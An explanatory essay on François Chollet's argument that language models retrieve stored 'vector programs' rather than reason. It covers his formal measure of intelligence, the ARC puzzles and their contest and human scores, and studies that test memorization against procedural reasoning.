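# François Chollet's argument that language models retrieve memorized programs instead of reasoning

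## Intelligence as the efficiency of learning new skills

François Chollet is a software engineer and AI researcher who created Keras, a popular library for building neural networks, and ARC, a set of visual puzzles for testing machine reasoning. He worked at Google for ten years and then co-founded the research lab Ndea, according to The Decoder's *Ndea's deep learning-guided program synthesis aims to create AI*. He argues that intelligence is how efficiently a system learns new skills. In his view, large language models mostly retrieve stored solution patterns, so they can become more skilful without becoming more intelligent.

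A language model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. Developers train it on text by having it predict the next token (a word or a piece of one), then slightly adjusting the weights to make the actual next token more likely. After training, they freeze the weights, and the same fixed function answers every user's questions. This stage is called inference. In the third edition of his textbook, *Deep Learning with Python*, Chollet compares the frozen model to a static database, which fits past data and cannot adapt to a changing future.

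Describing language models as databases is a claim about how they work. Chollet's definition of intelligence is older, and a person could accept one and reject the other. He developed the definition in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) because he objected that AI researchers kept measuring skill when they wanted to know about intelligence.

### Why skill at a task proves little

His main example is chess. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world's best player, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 without planning, studying or learning as people do. In the 1970s many researchers had thought a machine would need to do all of this to play well, because they believed chess called on the whole range of human reasoning. Deep Blue's builders learned how to make a chess machine but very little about human thought.

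Chess skill in a person is good evidence of intelligence. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong player must have learned it, and could have used the same ability to learn many other things. That inference fails for a machine because its developers can produce the skill in two other ways. They can write their own knowledge into the program, which gives it strong priors (what a system knows about a task before it encounters it), or they can supply unlimited training data. Chollet imagines a program that only stores situations with good responses and, when a new situation comes up, finds the nearest stored one. Given enough data, this lookup table would beat any video game, but it would have almost no ability to handle anything new.

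OpenAI Five, a system that played the video game Dota 2, came close to this in practice. It trained on 45,000 years of play and beat top human players in a restricted version of the game, with 16 of the more than 100 characters. Within days of its public release, players who were not champions found strategies that beat it reliably.

Chollet accepts that skill at a task never demonstrates intelligence in a machine unless the task consists of learning a broad range of new tasks. Without that exception, no machine could ever demonstrate intelligence, and his view would be untestable. He regards intelligence as a process and skill as its product, so the intelligence behind a chess program is that of the engineers who wrote it. Critics of AI are often accused of moving the goalposts because each time a machine does something clever, they deny that it was real thinking. Chollet thinks this complaint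 mistakes the skill for the intelligence that produced it.

So a test of intelligence should measure how well a system handles what it has not met before, and Chollet divides this ability into levels. A program that plays tic-tac-toe by checking every possible game does not generalize at all, because its search already covers every situation that can arise. Local generalization means handling new cases of a familiar kind, as when an image classifier trained on many labelled photographs of cats and dogs sorts new ones. Broad generalization means handling a whole domain, including situations the designers did not foresee. A robot that could make a cup of coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen would show this level of generalization.

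Extreme generalization is the ability to handle entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with anything encountered before. The textbook gives the example of a moon landing. Engineers can work out the physics and succeed in one or a few attempts, while a neural network learning by trial might need millions of launches. In 2019 Chollet placed deep learning at the level of local generalization and thought that arguably no AI system had reached broad generalization.

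Chollet adds that a test situation must be new to the developers as well as to the system. Otherwise a developer can solve the problem in advance and put the answer into the program.

### The formal definition

Chollet then defines these ideas mathematically. A *task* produces situations, scores responses to them and returns feedback. For example, a game of chess is a task, and a board position is a situation. An *intelligent system* has an internal state, a function that generates skill programs, and a rule for updating its state after feedback. A *skill program* is a fixed procedure for one task, which the system produces by learning. It takes in a situation and outputs a response, and it may keep some working memory between situations.

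In the training phase, the task generates a situation, and the system generates a skill program without knowing that situation. The program responds to the situation, and the task scores the response and returns feedback. The system and the task then update their states, and the cycle repeats. At the end of training, the system generates a final skill program, which responds to a separate series of situations in the evaluation phase without the system's involvement. The program's skill is its average total score over all possible runs of the evaluation. Skill is therefore a property of the program, while intelligence is a property of the system that generated it.

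Chollet measures how much a system had to learn using *algorithmic complexity*, a concept from algorithmic information theory. The algorithmic complexity $H(s)$ of a string of bits $s$ is the length of the shortest program that outputs $s$ on a fixed universal Turing machine, an idealized computer that can run any program. $H(s_1|s_2)$ is the length of the shortest program that outputs $s_1$ when given $s_2$ as input. Programs are strings of bits too, so the measure applies to them.

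*Generalization difficulty* is the gap between what sufficed in training and what evaluation demands. In a shorter notation than Chollet's own:

$$GD = \frac{H(S|R)}{H(S)}$$

The task is $T$, the level of skill is $\theta$, and the curriculum $C$ is the sequence of situations, responses and feedback in training. $S$ is the shortest program that reaches skill $\theta$ on the task in evaluation, and $R$ is the shortest program that performs optimally on the training situations in $C$. The ratio runs from 0 to 1. The formula gives the fraction of $S$ that is still missing given $R$, although Chollet's prose describes it as the fraction that $R$ "explains".

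In an example from the paper, the shortest program that fits the training data discards information needed for evaluation. The training data has two points on a line, −0.75 with the label "false" and 0.15 with the label "true". The short rule "true if above zero" fits both, but it fails on the evaluation point −0.1, whose label is "true". A longer program that stores the training points and copies the label of the nearest one gets it right.

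This first formula ignores what the developers built in. A second version adds the system as it stood before training, $L_0$ ($L$ for learner), to the free inputs:

$$GD_L = \frac{H(S|R, L_0)}{H(S)}$$

*Priors* are the share of the solution that the starting system already supplies, again between 0 and 1:

$$P = \frac{H(S) - H(S|L_0)}{H(S)}$$

*Experience* is the relevant and new information that reaches the system during training. At step $t$ the system is in the condition $L_t$ and receives the data $d_t$, which consist of the situation, the response and the feedback. The experience of that step, and then of the whole curriculum, is

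$$E_t = H(S|L_t) - H(S|L_t, d_t)$$

$$E = \frac{1}{H(S)} \sum_t E_t$$

The sum is calculated step by step, so it counts a fact again if a slow learner fails to learn it the first time and the fact reappears. The learner's total can therefore exceed 1.

The measure of intelligence puts the pieces together:

$$I = \operatorname{Avg}_T \left[\omega_T \, \theta_T \sum_C p_C \, \frac{GD_L}{P + E}\right]$$

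$\operatorname{Avg}_T$ is the average over all tasks in the chosen scope. $\theta_T$ is the skill at which task $T$ counts as solved, and $\omega_T$ is the value the evaluator places on solving it. $GD_L$, $P$ and $E$ use the same skill level $\theta_T$. The sum runs over every curriculum $C$ after which the system solves the task, and $p_C$ is the probability of each one. A learner that succeeds only some of the time scores lower because its failures add nothing to the sum. Chollet also gives a version that replaces the fixed threshold with the highest skill each system can reach. In simplified form, each task contributes skill times generalization difficulty, divided by priors plus experience.

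This example uses invented numbers. The scope is a single task, the shortest solution is 1,000 bits long, and $\omega_T \cdot \theta_T$ equals 1. Systems A and B both start with 200 relevant bits, so each has priors of 0.2. Generalization difficulty is 0.4 for both. They go through the same 100 training steps, and both are certain to reach the threshold. A absorbs everything useful in the first ten steps, at 60 bits a step, which makes 600 bits, or experience of 0.6. B learns more slowly, so each of the 100 steps contains 18 useful bits that it has still not taken in, for a total of 1,800 bits, or experience of 1.8. A scores 0.4 / (0.2 + 0.6) = 0.5, and B scores 0.4 / (0.2 + 1.8) = 0.2. A test of only the finished skill programs would give both systems the same result.

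If a system's developers wrote the full solution into it beforehand, its priors are 1 and its generalization difficulty is 0, so its score is also 0. Generalization difficulty also falls to 0 if the training data covers the task so densely that the shortest program for the training situations also passes the evaluation.

The formula accounts only for information. Two systems with the same priors and experience that learned the same task from three examples would score equally, even if one ran on a laptop and the other used as much electricity as a city. Chollet lists computation, time, energy and risk as other kinds of efficiency that could be added to the definition later.

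### Where a frozen language model fits

Chollet illustrates the split between learner and product with neural networks that play games. The training algorithm is an intelligent system, and the network it outputs, in inference mode, is a skill program. By analogy, a language model's training process is the learner, and the model with frozen weights is the product. The textbook similarly groups trained neural networks with thermostats and list-sorting programs, as automatons that carry out what an earlier process put into them.

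The analogy fits the weights, but it settles less about the model in use than it seems to. Chollet lets a skill program keep working memory and adapt to new situations within its task, and he calls the evaluation phase a conceptual device because real tests involve the whole system adapting as it goes. His formalism also allows the boundary to be drawn elsewhere, with the text in front of the model as the system's state, which each new piece of text updates, and the fixed weights as the function that generates a procedure for the task at hand. The definition can't determine whether a frozen model generates good procedures for unfamiliar tasks, so that has to be tested by experiment.

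### Objections to the definition

No one can calculate the score because it depends on algorithmic complexity, which is uncomputable. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) attributes this to the halting problem. To be sure that a program is the shortest one with a given output, we would have to know what every shorter program does, including those that run forever, and no general method can tell which ones will stop.

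In *On a measure of intelligence*, the logician Yuri Gurevich (2024) adds that no computable function even stays within a fixed error of the true complexity, and that Chollet's ratios depend heavily on the choice of programming language. Switching languages can add a constant to every complexity, which hardly matters when comparing very long strings but can greatly distort a ratio. In Gurevich's example, a task has a difficulty of 1/100, or 0.01. In a language that adds a million to both numbers, the difficulty becomes 1,000,001/1,000,100, or almost 1. He grants that one could, in principle, settle on a single language with little built into it. He also notes that Chollet proves no theorems with the formalism, and he doubts that the approach needs it.

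Chollet's equations specify clearly which quantities matter and how they trade off, but his plain-language definition of intelligence doesn't depend on them. No real language model has a calculated score on his measure, so a claim that some model scores low rests on judgment or on a substitute test.

Gurevich accepts that skill-acquisition efficiency is a manifestation of intelligence but doubts that it is the whole of it. He also put the question to Leslie Valiant, a Turing Award winner, who asked what real-world phenomenon Chollet's model corresponds to. Chollet had claimed less than this challenge implies. He wants a definition that researchers can use as a target, and he says outright that his is not the "one true" definition and that he isn't seeking consensus. This makes the definition hard to refute, but it also means that a system that falls short of it may still be intelligent in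 some other reasonable sense.

One such sense already had a formula. Legg and Hutter (2006), in *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

The agent is $\pi$, and $E$ is the set of all computable environments in which the total reward is limited. $V_{\mu}^{\pi}$ is the agent's expected total reward in environment $\mu$. $K(\mu)$ is the algorithmic complexity of that environment, so simple environments count for more. This measure is uncomputable too, as its inventors say, and it depends on the choice of reference machine.

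Deep Blue scores poorly under both definitions; under Legg and Hutter's, this is because it does well in one environment and badly in the rest. The definitions differ on a system that is skilled in a great many environments because of extensive priors or training. Legg and Hutter's formula has no term for priors or past experience, so such a system would score high. Under Chollet's definition, it could score close to zero. Much of the disagreement over whether language models are intelligent comes down to this difference.

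Chollet also thinks Legg and Hutter's goal of a single scale for every possible agent makes no sense, and he ties his own scale to tasks that matter to people, through the values $\omega_T$. He compares general intelligence to physical fitness, which lets a person run, swim and climb but not survive on the surface of Venus. Human thought has similar limits. People are good at finding a short route through a handful of points on a map, but they do worse than a very simple rule of thumb when the goal is the longest route. A scale based on human tasks may suit machines badly. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, argue that AI is likely to combine superhuman ability in some domains with subhuman performance in others, sometimes within the same domain. An average over human tasks would hide that pattern. Chollet could reply that he only offered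 a measure relative to a scope, and he does call the choice of scope subjective.

The objection from evolution is harder to answer. In the June 2024 interview *Francois Chollet*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel pointed out that our ancestors had billions of years of evolution to learn about space and physical objects. If that counts as training, a child who solves a new puzzle quickly is drawing on a vast amount of inherited experience, and the contrast with a model that needed much of the internet seems smaller.

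Chollet replied in the 2019 paper that evolution transfers information from the environment into the genome at a very low rate. It can record only facts that affect survival and reproduction and stay true over very long periods. Humans therefore cannot have much innate knowledge specific to their species, and what innate knowledge they have is ancient and largely shared with other primates. The textbook adds that evolution could not have encoded in DNA the exact sequence of actions a person needs to get through today.

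This rules out the idea that evolution stored the answers, but it is a weaker argument against the idea that evolution stored a few very useful hints, because Chollet's formula for priors measures how relevant they are to a task, regardless of their size. If the shortest solution to a puzzle is 1,000 bits long and inherited assumptions about objects and symmetry supply 700 of them (again, invented numbers), the priors are 0.7, however small the genome. Chollet himself calls such innate assumptions the source of people's power to learn. He makes no deduction at all for inherited learning strategies, because he counts them as intelligence itself. But a language model may also pick up ways of learning from its training, and it is not obvious why those should count as knowledge gained from data when a child's count as intelligence. The answer depends on the line between knowing things and knowing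 how to learn, which Chollet concedes in a footnote is subjective. To get around this in practice, he compares only systems that start with similar priors, which requires a test that assumes no more than people know from birth.

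## The ARC puzzles and why they were meant to defeat memorization

Chollet published a test of this kind in the same 2019 paper. The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1, consists of 1,000 visual puzzles that resemble the items in an IQ test. Each puzzle, or task, starts with a few demonstrations (3.3 on average), which are pairs of input and output grids. Within a puzzle, the same unstated rule turns every input into its output. The test-taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new input, or rarely to two or three.

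The grids are rectangles of cells, each in one of ten colours. They measure between 1 and 30 cells on each side, with a median height of 9 and a median width of 10. The test-taker decides the size of the output grid and fills in every cell, and a single wrong cell makes the answer wrong. Chollet originally allowed three attempts, to make up for ambiguous puzzles and mistakes in entering the answer. The leaderboard that opened in 2024 allowed two attempts.

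In an invented example, the first demonstration has a black grid with a blue L-shape of four cells on the left and a red pair of cells on the right. The output is a smaller grid that holds only the blue L. Several rules would fit: copy the blue shape, copy the shape on the left, or copy the largest shape. In the second demonstration, a green bar of three cells is on the left and a red cross of five cells is on the right, and the output holds only the red cross. Of those three rules, only "copy the largest shape" fits both demonstrations. The test input has a yellow pair, a blue bar of three and a grey block two cells high and three cells wide, so the answer is an all-grey grid the size of that block.

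A program for this rule needs three steps:

```
shapes  = find_objects(grid)
largest = pick_max(shapes, size)
output  = crop(grid, largest)
```

Many real tasks take more steps, but people have written such programs for all 400 public training tasks. *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (2026) uses this collection, which comes with an open-source language of grid operations.

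Chollet and the entrepreneur Mike Knoop later founded the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs contests on the test. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-1* lists four sets of tasks:

| Set | Tasks | Who can see them | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 400 | Everyone | Learning the format, with easier tasks |
| Public evaluation | 400 | Everyone | Developers' own measurements |
| Semi-private | 100 | The foundation, and the companies whose models it tests | Testing closed commercial models, since mid-2024 |
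| Private | 100 | The foundation | Official contest scores |

Scores on different sets aren't directly comparable. Chollet made the private tasks last and has said that they may be harder on average.

### Familiar knowledge, unfamiliar tasks

The tasks require only core knowledge, the basic grasp of the world that young children have. Chollet took the idea from developmental psychology and listed four parts:

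- Objects: cells that touch or share a colour form a thing, which persists when noise or another thing covers part of it, and which can affect other things by contact.
- Goals: some puzzles look like the beginning and end of a purposeful action, such as a line that takes an efficient route to a target.
- Numbers: counting, comparing, sorting, and simple addition and subtraction, with quantities below about ten.
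- Geometry and topology: lines, rectangles, symmetry, rotation, scaling, copying, and being inside or outside something.

The ARC puzzles contain no language because language is a cultural product. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Series* gives the example of a test in written English, which would disadvantage people who don't know English and any AI system that hadn't trained on a lot of text.

It is unclear exactly what counts as core knowledge. In the 2024 interview, Patel said that he recognized a puzzle about a line bouncing off a wall partly because he had played arcade games like Pong. Chollet counted bouncing as core knowledge, and he thinks children acquire most core knowledge through experience by the age of four. In 2019 he had acknowledged that the nature of innate human knowledge was an open problem and that ARC might not capture it well.

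Every task is also meant to be new. Chollet made most of the tasks by hand, because if one program had generated them all, a developer could have reverse-engineered it and solved every task. Keeping some tasks hidden makes them new to developers too.

Chollet drew an inference about language models from these two choices by elimination. The models surely have the core knowledge, since they have read far more than any person, and the puzzles aren't complex, because their solutions are very short Python programs. If models still fail where children succeed, he told Patel, the remaining explanation is that no one can memorize the solutions in advance and the models can't build new ones on the spot. The inference holds only if nothing else about the puzzles makes them hard for a language model.

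### Scores from 2020 to autumn 2024

The first contest ran in 2020 on Kaggle, a website for machine-learning competitions. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper on a later version of the test, 913 teams entered and the winner scored about 20% on the private set. The winner used discrete program search, which tries combinations of explicit operations until one fits all the demonstrations. Melanie Mitchell reports in *On the "ARC-AGI" $1 Million Reasoning Challenge* (2024) that the two best entries together reached 31%. Entrants also tried GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of that year, on the public tasks, and by Chollet's account it scored zero.

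This kind of search soon needs a lot of computation. Chollet put the usual number of hand-written operations at 100 to 200. With 150, there are about 76 billion possible sequences of five, not counting the choice of what to apply each operation to, so even a short solution can be very hard to find.

A team called MindsAI, led by Jack Cole, took the lead in 2023 with a small language model. Mitchell gives its score on the private set as 34% that year and 43% by the summer of 2024. The team first trained the model on a huge number of generated puzzles resembling ARC tasks. Then, for each test task, it used test-time fine-tuning, a further round of training on that one task:

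1. Take the task's few demonstrations and make many variations of them. For example, rotating both grids or consistently swapping two colours usually gives another valid demonstration.
2. Train the model briefly on these variations, so that its weights change to suit the task.
3. Have the adjusted model produce the answer for the test input.

In the interview, Chollet said that the method would score only 1–2% without this step, compared with about 35% with it. He saw this as support for his view, since the model did well only when its weights were no longer frozen. He also objected to the use of millions of practice puzzles, which children don't need.

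In June 2024, Ryan Greenblatt reported a result in *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o* that fits Chollet's view less easily. He left the weights of GPT-4o, then OpenAI's leading model, unchanged. For each task he had it write about 5,000 Python programs, picked the 12 most promising, showed the model their errors and collected about 3,000 revisions. He then chose the answer by a vote among the programs that reproduced all the demonstrations. This method solved 50% of a sample of 100 public evaluation tasks, with a standard error of 5 points. Without the revisions it solved 37%, and each doubling of the number of programs added about 3 points.

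Greenblatt argued that GPT-4o must have learned something from the demonstrations. A few thousand random Python programs would almost certainly not include a correct one, so the model's guesses had to be fairly close to the rule. If the tasks are as new as Chollet says, those guesses can't all have been stored solutions.

Mitchell thought the method violated the spirit of the test. She compared it to a chess computer that examines vast numbers of moves because it lacks a human player's grasp of the position, and she doubted that it involved any abstraction. The comparison shows how inefficient the method was, but Chollet's formula penalizes a system for its priors and experience, not for its computation. He also told Patel that letting a model write and run code was legitimate. By his standards, the stronger objection to Greenblatt's result is how much GPT-4o had already learned from its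 training data, which probably included the public ARC tasks.

Later tests give some reason to think that leaked answers weren't the main cause. ARC Prize credits Greenblatt with 43% on the semi-private set, using 2,048 programs per task. *H-ARC* (LeGris, Vong and colleagues, 2024) reports 42% for his approach on the public evaluation set with two attempts. If GPT-4o had relied heavily on memorized answers to the public tasks, its score should have dropped on the hidden ones, unless those happened to be easier. *H-ARC* also reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with minimal prompting and no search, solved 21% of 150 public evaluation tasks in two attempts.

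The 2024 ARC Prize contest drew 1,430 teams and offered a grand prize for reaching 85%, which no team did. Test-time fine-tuning again produced the winning score, which was 53.5% on the private set.

### How well people do

The 85% target came from a belief about human performance. Chollet told Patel that average people had scored about 85%, that smart people should manage 90–95%, and that even a five-year-old could get over half. The 85% figure comes from a New York University study in which people hired online for small jobs averaged 83.8% on only 40 tasks, all from the easier training set.

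LeGris and colleagues, also at New York University, repeated the test with 1,729 crowd workers and all 800 public tasks. Each person received five tasks in most cases, and about ten people tried each task. The averages were lower:

| Attempts allowed | Training tasks solved | Public evaluation tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| One | 59.9% | 47.8% |
| Two | 72.6% | 60.2% |
| Three | 76.2% | 64.2% |

These figures are uncertain because a quarter of the people in the evaluation group dropped out early. Depending on what the missing answers would have been, the three-attempt score on evaluation tasks could be anywhere from 55.9% to 68.9%, which is still well below 85%.

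This shrinks the gap between people and machines. With two attempts on the public evaluation set, the average crowd worker beat Greenblatt's method by 18 points, rather than the 43 that the 85% figure would imply. But an average also reflects pay and effort, and LeGris and colleagues stress that for 790 of the 800 tasks, at least one person found the solution. People also made better use of being told that an answer was wrong. A second attempt raised their score on evaluation tasks by about a quarter, compared with 9% for Greenblatt's method.

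Chollet was right that people can solve these puzzles without practice, but he overstated how reliably they do it. About one participant in six solved none of the evaluation tasks they tried. No one would conclude that these people can only retrieve memorized programs, so a low score alone doesn't prove that about a language model either.

### Whether the models could see the puzzles

Chollet's elimination argument left out the possibility that models failed because they couldn't process the grids' layout properly. People look at coloured pictures, but developers usually give a language model the grid as digits, row by row. Two cells that touch vertically in the picture may be dozens of tokens apart in the text. Patel raised this objection and pointed out that a person would struggle with strings of digits too.

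Chollet replied that the grids are small and easy to write out as a sequence. He said that a language model fine-tuned on some of the tasks does fine on small variations of them. He concluded that the model can read the grids and represent the solutions, and that it fails only on unfamiliar tasks. But fine-tuning on a task could also improve a model's reading of that task's grids, so his reply doesn't show that a model without this training can read the grids of a new task.

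Several results suggest that language models often couldn't read the grids accurately. *LLMs and the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus* reports that GPT-4 solved only 13 of 50 of the most straightforward tasks when the grids were given as text, and attributes many failures to difficulty picking out objects in a sequence. GPT-4o had trouble with images too. Greenblatt found that it couldn't extract the colours from images of grids larger than 12 by 12 and was quite bad even at 8 by 8.

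The most direct test is in *LLMs struggle with perception, not reasoning, in ARC-AGI* (2024), by Mikel Bober-Irizar, who blogs as anokas. He sorted the public evaluation tasks by the total number of cells in their demonstrations. Language models from before December 2024 did well on the smallest tasks but struggled above about 512 cells, and most tasks have around 1,000 cells. Human scores did not fall as tasks got larger. LeGris and colleagues likewise found no relation between the size of the answer grid and human success on the evaluation set, and only a weak one on the training set.

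Bober-Irizar then took 39 tasks that o1-mini, an OpenAI model from September 2024, had solved on its first try, and doubled every row and column. The rule stayed essentially the same, but the model solved only 8 of the enlarged versions. It may have misread the larger grids, or understood them but made mistakes writing out four times as many cells. In either case, it wouldn't have failed because the rule was new. Small puzzles are as new to a model as large ones, so novelty alone can't explain why scores fell with size.

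Cole's model supports Chollet's argument better than his reply to Patel does. It had trained on an enormous number of ARC-like grids, so it had presumably learned to read them. But by Chollet's account, it solved almost nothing until it adapted to the particular task. That account comes from a remark in an interview, and the model was far smaller than GPT-4o. Together, the results suggest that both novelty and grid size held back the models of 2024, and a raw ARC score can't separate their effects.

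Bober-Irizar leaves open whether the test or the models are at fault. One could argue that a general intelligence should cope with an awkward format, but failing to perceive a grid is still a different weakness from the reliance on memorized programs that Chollet inferred.

### How memorization could still win

Chollet acknowledged that the test had weaknesses. In 2019 he warned that its 1,000 tasks might overlap enough to allow shortcuts, and that no one had shown that ARC scores predict success at anything else. By 2024 he had found that some tasks were redundant and that others might resemble puzzles available online. The public tasks were also on GitHub, a code-sharing site whose contents developers use as training data, so a good score on them might come from memory. He recommended testing models on new, private puzzles that are obvious to people.

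Chollet also admitted that brute force might work. A developer could make hundreds of thousands of puzzles by hand and multiply them by computer into hundreds of millions, until some overlapped with the hidden tasks. Patel asked why intelligence mattered if sheer volume could replace it. Chollet answered that brute force works only when the range of possible tasks stays fixed, but life keeps changing.

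The answer defends Chollet's definition of intelligence but weakens the test as a measure of it, because a high score means little unless we know how the system was trained. Chollet accepted this in the interview. He wanted to see a language model score 80% without training on material designed to anticipate the test.

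## Language models as stores of vector programs

In the 2024 interview and an earlier essay, *How I think about LLM prompt engineering* (Chollet, 2023), Chollet describes what he thinks happens inside a language model, which ARC scores don't show. The essay starts with word2vec, a 2013 system that represents each word as a vector (a list of numbers) and places words that often occur together close to each other. These vectors allowed a kind of arithmetic that nobody had planned. Subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives a vector near "queen". A single fixed vector therefore works as a function that turns many male nouns into female ones.

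Language models also turn text into vectors, but they process the vectors through dozens of layers and can learn far more complex functions. Chollet calls such a function a vector program. It is stored in the model's weights and transforms the model's internal representations, and he thinks a large model contains millions of them. He told Patel that these programs form because of compression. A model has a fixed number of weights, so it can't store every pattern separately, and training builds new functions from parts of old ones.

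In this picture, a prompt works like a database query. Chollet's example is a request to rewrite a poem in the style of Shakespeare:

1. The words "rewrite the following poem in the style of" are the program key, which points to a place in the store.
2. "Shakespeare" and the poem are the inputs. With a different poet's name, the key would still point to the same program.
3. The model runs the program on the inputs, and the output is the new poem.

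This store is continuous, unlike an ordinary database, which holds separate entries. The prompt "Lyrically rephrase this text in the style of" points to a nearby place that holds a slightly different program. The model can also land between stored programs and produce things that were never in its training data, some useful and some nonsense. Chollet uses this to explain why people try different wordings of a prompt, which he describes as a search for the program that works best.

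In the essay, Chollet called the database analogy only a mental model and recommended keeping others in mind, but in the interview he treated it as a description of how language models work and argued from it that they have limits. Using the analogy this way requires evidence from inside the models.

### A program key inside real models

In the same month as the essay, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, reported something that resembles a program key. They gave models prompts with several examples of a simple task, such as words paired with their opposites. They then looked at the attention heads, which are the components that move information between positions in the text:

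1. Record each head's average output over many prompts for the task.
2. Shuffle the examples so that no rule connects inputs and outputs, which makes the model less likely to answer correctly.
3. Put one head's recorded average back in, and measure how much the probability of the correct answer rises.
4. Repeat this for every head, and add up the averages of the heads with the largest effects across tasks.

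The sum is the function vector for task $t$:

$$v_t = \sum_{h \in A} \bar{a}_h^t$$

Here $A$ is the chosen set of heads, and $\bar{a}_h^t$ is the average output of head $h$ on prompts for the task. For the largest model, Llama 2 with 70 billion weights, $A$ contained 100 of the 5,120 heads.

Todd and colleagues then added the vector to the model's internal state while it processed a single word with no examples. Across six tasks, Llama 2's accuracy rose from 8.2% to 83.8%. They counted only words that the model got right when given ten examples, so the result measures how much of an existing ability the vector can trigger.

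The vector triggers the task but doesn't perform it. Adding it in the late layers had much less effect, which suggests that later computation performs the task. This fits Chollet's division between a key and a stored program. Adding two function vectors together also triggered a combination of their tasks to some extent.

Later attempts had mixed results. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) describes another way to extract function vectors, but *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) reports that function vectors failed to trigger tasks without examples in Google's Gemma 3 models. The tasks in the original experiments were also familiar, such as translating words or naming capital cities. Those experiments are good evidence that models sometimes retrieve programs, but they can't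 show that models do nothing else.

### Two meanings of reasoning

Chollet told Patel that "reasoning" can mean two things. In program retrieval, a system finds a stored template that fits the problem, fills in the new values and runs it. In program synthesis, no stored template fits, so the system builds a new program from pieces of existing ones. He doesn't mind calling retrieval "reasoning", but he thinks synthesis is much harder and that language models are very poor at it.

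Patel brought up a problem from GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems on which the best models of 2024 scored about 95%. A class has 30 students. One-fifth are 12 years old, one-third are 13 and one-tenth are 11. How many are none of these ages?

A model could retrieve a template for the whole problem, "total × (1 − sum of the fractions)", and fill in the numbers to get 11. Or it might have only separate operations for taking a fraction, adding and subtracting. It would then have to work out that it should calculate 6, 10 and 3, add them to get 19, and subtract that from 30. Both methods give 11, so we can't tell from a correct answer which one the model used.

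The distinction also depends on the size of the templates. If a model stores only small operations, putting them in the right order for a new problem counts as synthesis under Chollet's definition. His account of compression suggests that models store small, reusable pieces, which they would probably have to combine to solve new problems.

Patel objected that people drill too. Children practise the same kinds of algebra problem for years, and we say they have learned algebra, not memorized it. Chollet agreed that people memorize most of what they learn in school, including the procedure for addition, but replied that they aren't limited to memory. He is consistent in saying that both children and machines memorize. But this means that retrieving a procedure for school arithmetic doesn't set models apart from people, so any difference has to show up on unfamiliar problems.

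Chollet called GSM8K a memorization benchmark. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) tested one version of this charge with GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new problems that people wrote in the same style. People found the two sets about equally hard, solving an average of 4.07 old problems and 4.36 new ones in 15 minutes. Some models did up to 8% worse on the new set, which suggests they had partly memorized the old one. The leading models of mid-2024 showed little or no drop. Even Phi-2, a small model with a 6% drop, solved more than half of the new problems.

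These results show that the models did more than memorize answers. The models could still have used stored templates, because the problem writers saw three GSM8K problems as a guide and used only the same four arithmetic operations.

In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), Ruis, Mozes and colleagues used a statistical method to estimate how the probability of an answer would change if a given document had counted for more or less in training. They ranked 5 million documents by this estimate for two models from the company Cohere, using 40 factual questions and 40 mathematical ones.

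For factual questions, the answer appeared in the 500 most influential documents 55% of the time for the smaller model and 30% for the larger, but for mathematical questions it almost never did. A document that influenced one mathematical problem usually influenced others of the same type, even though the numbers were different. Many of these documents showed how to solve the problem with a formula or code.

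Ruis and colleagues concluded that the models' approach to reasoning is "unlike retrieval". They meant the retrieval of answers, whereas Chollet claims that models retrieve procedures. A model that learned a method from many documents and applied it to new numbers would produce the same pattern. The study supports Chollet's idea that models store reusable procedures. It leaves open whether models can combine these procedures into new ones, because it covered only simple kinds of problem that the models already solved at least 80% of the time.

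### Decoding ciphers

Shift ciphers allow a sharper test because the same rule applies to familiar and unfamiliar shifts. To encode a message, you move each letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet, so a shift of three turns "dog" into "grj". Chollet told Patel that models can handle shifts of three or five, which are common online, but fail at an arbitrary number like nine. He concluded that they had memorized particular cases instead of learning the general algorithm.

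McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, had tested GPT-4 on all 25 possible shifts of the Caesar cipher. The prompt named the shift and gave an example, but didn't ask the model to show its work. GPT-4 decoded 82% of sentences at a shift of 1, 76% at 3 and at least 50% at 13, the three most common shifts in a large sample of web text. At every other shift it scored below 3%. Chollet was wrong about a shift of 5, but the overall pattern matched his description.

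The pattern changed when GPT-4 wrote out its steps. In *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024) had it decode single words one letter at a time. Without the steps, its accuracy was zero at most shifts. With them, it averaged 32%. Accuracy with the steps fell as the shift grew from 1 to 12 and recovered at the largest shifts, where moving back 25 places is the same as moving forward one.

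A general counting procedure with some chance of error at each step would produce this slope, but a set of memorized cases wouldn't. Accuracy also spiked at a shift of 13, the most common one, so memory helped too. Depending on how likely the correct word was, accuracy ranged from 26% to 70%.

GPT-4 must have supplied much of the procedure itself, because it did about as well when the steps of the worked example in its prompt contained many errors. This is evidence against an objection Chollet could raise, that the example supplied the procedure. The model did need to write the letters down, since the benefit disappeared when Prabhakar and colleagues told it to work through the same steps but write an asterisk in place of each letter.

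Musawi and Lu (2025), in *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks*, later tested GPT-4o with a simple request that left it free to show its work. It did so when decoding but not when encoding. They used 25 texts for each combination:

| Task | Words | Shift 3 | Shift 6 | Shift 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoding, with steps | Real | 100% | 80% | 68% |
| Decoding, with steps | Nonsense | 28% | 40% | 32% |
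| Encoding, no steps | Real | 64% | 0% | 0% |
| Encoding, no steps | Nonsense | 4% | 0% | 4% |

Without working step by step, GPT-4o could encode real words only at the familiar shift, as Chollet's account predicts. When it worked step by step, it decoded most real texts even at a shift of nine.

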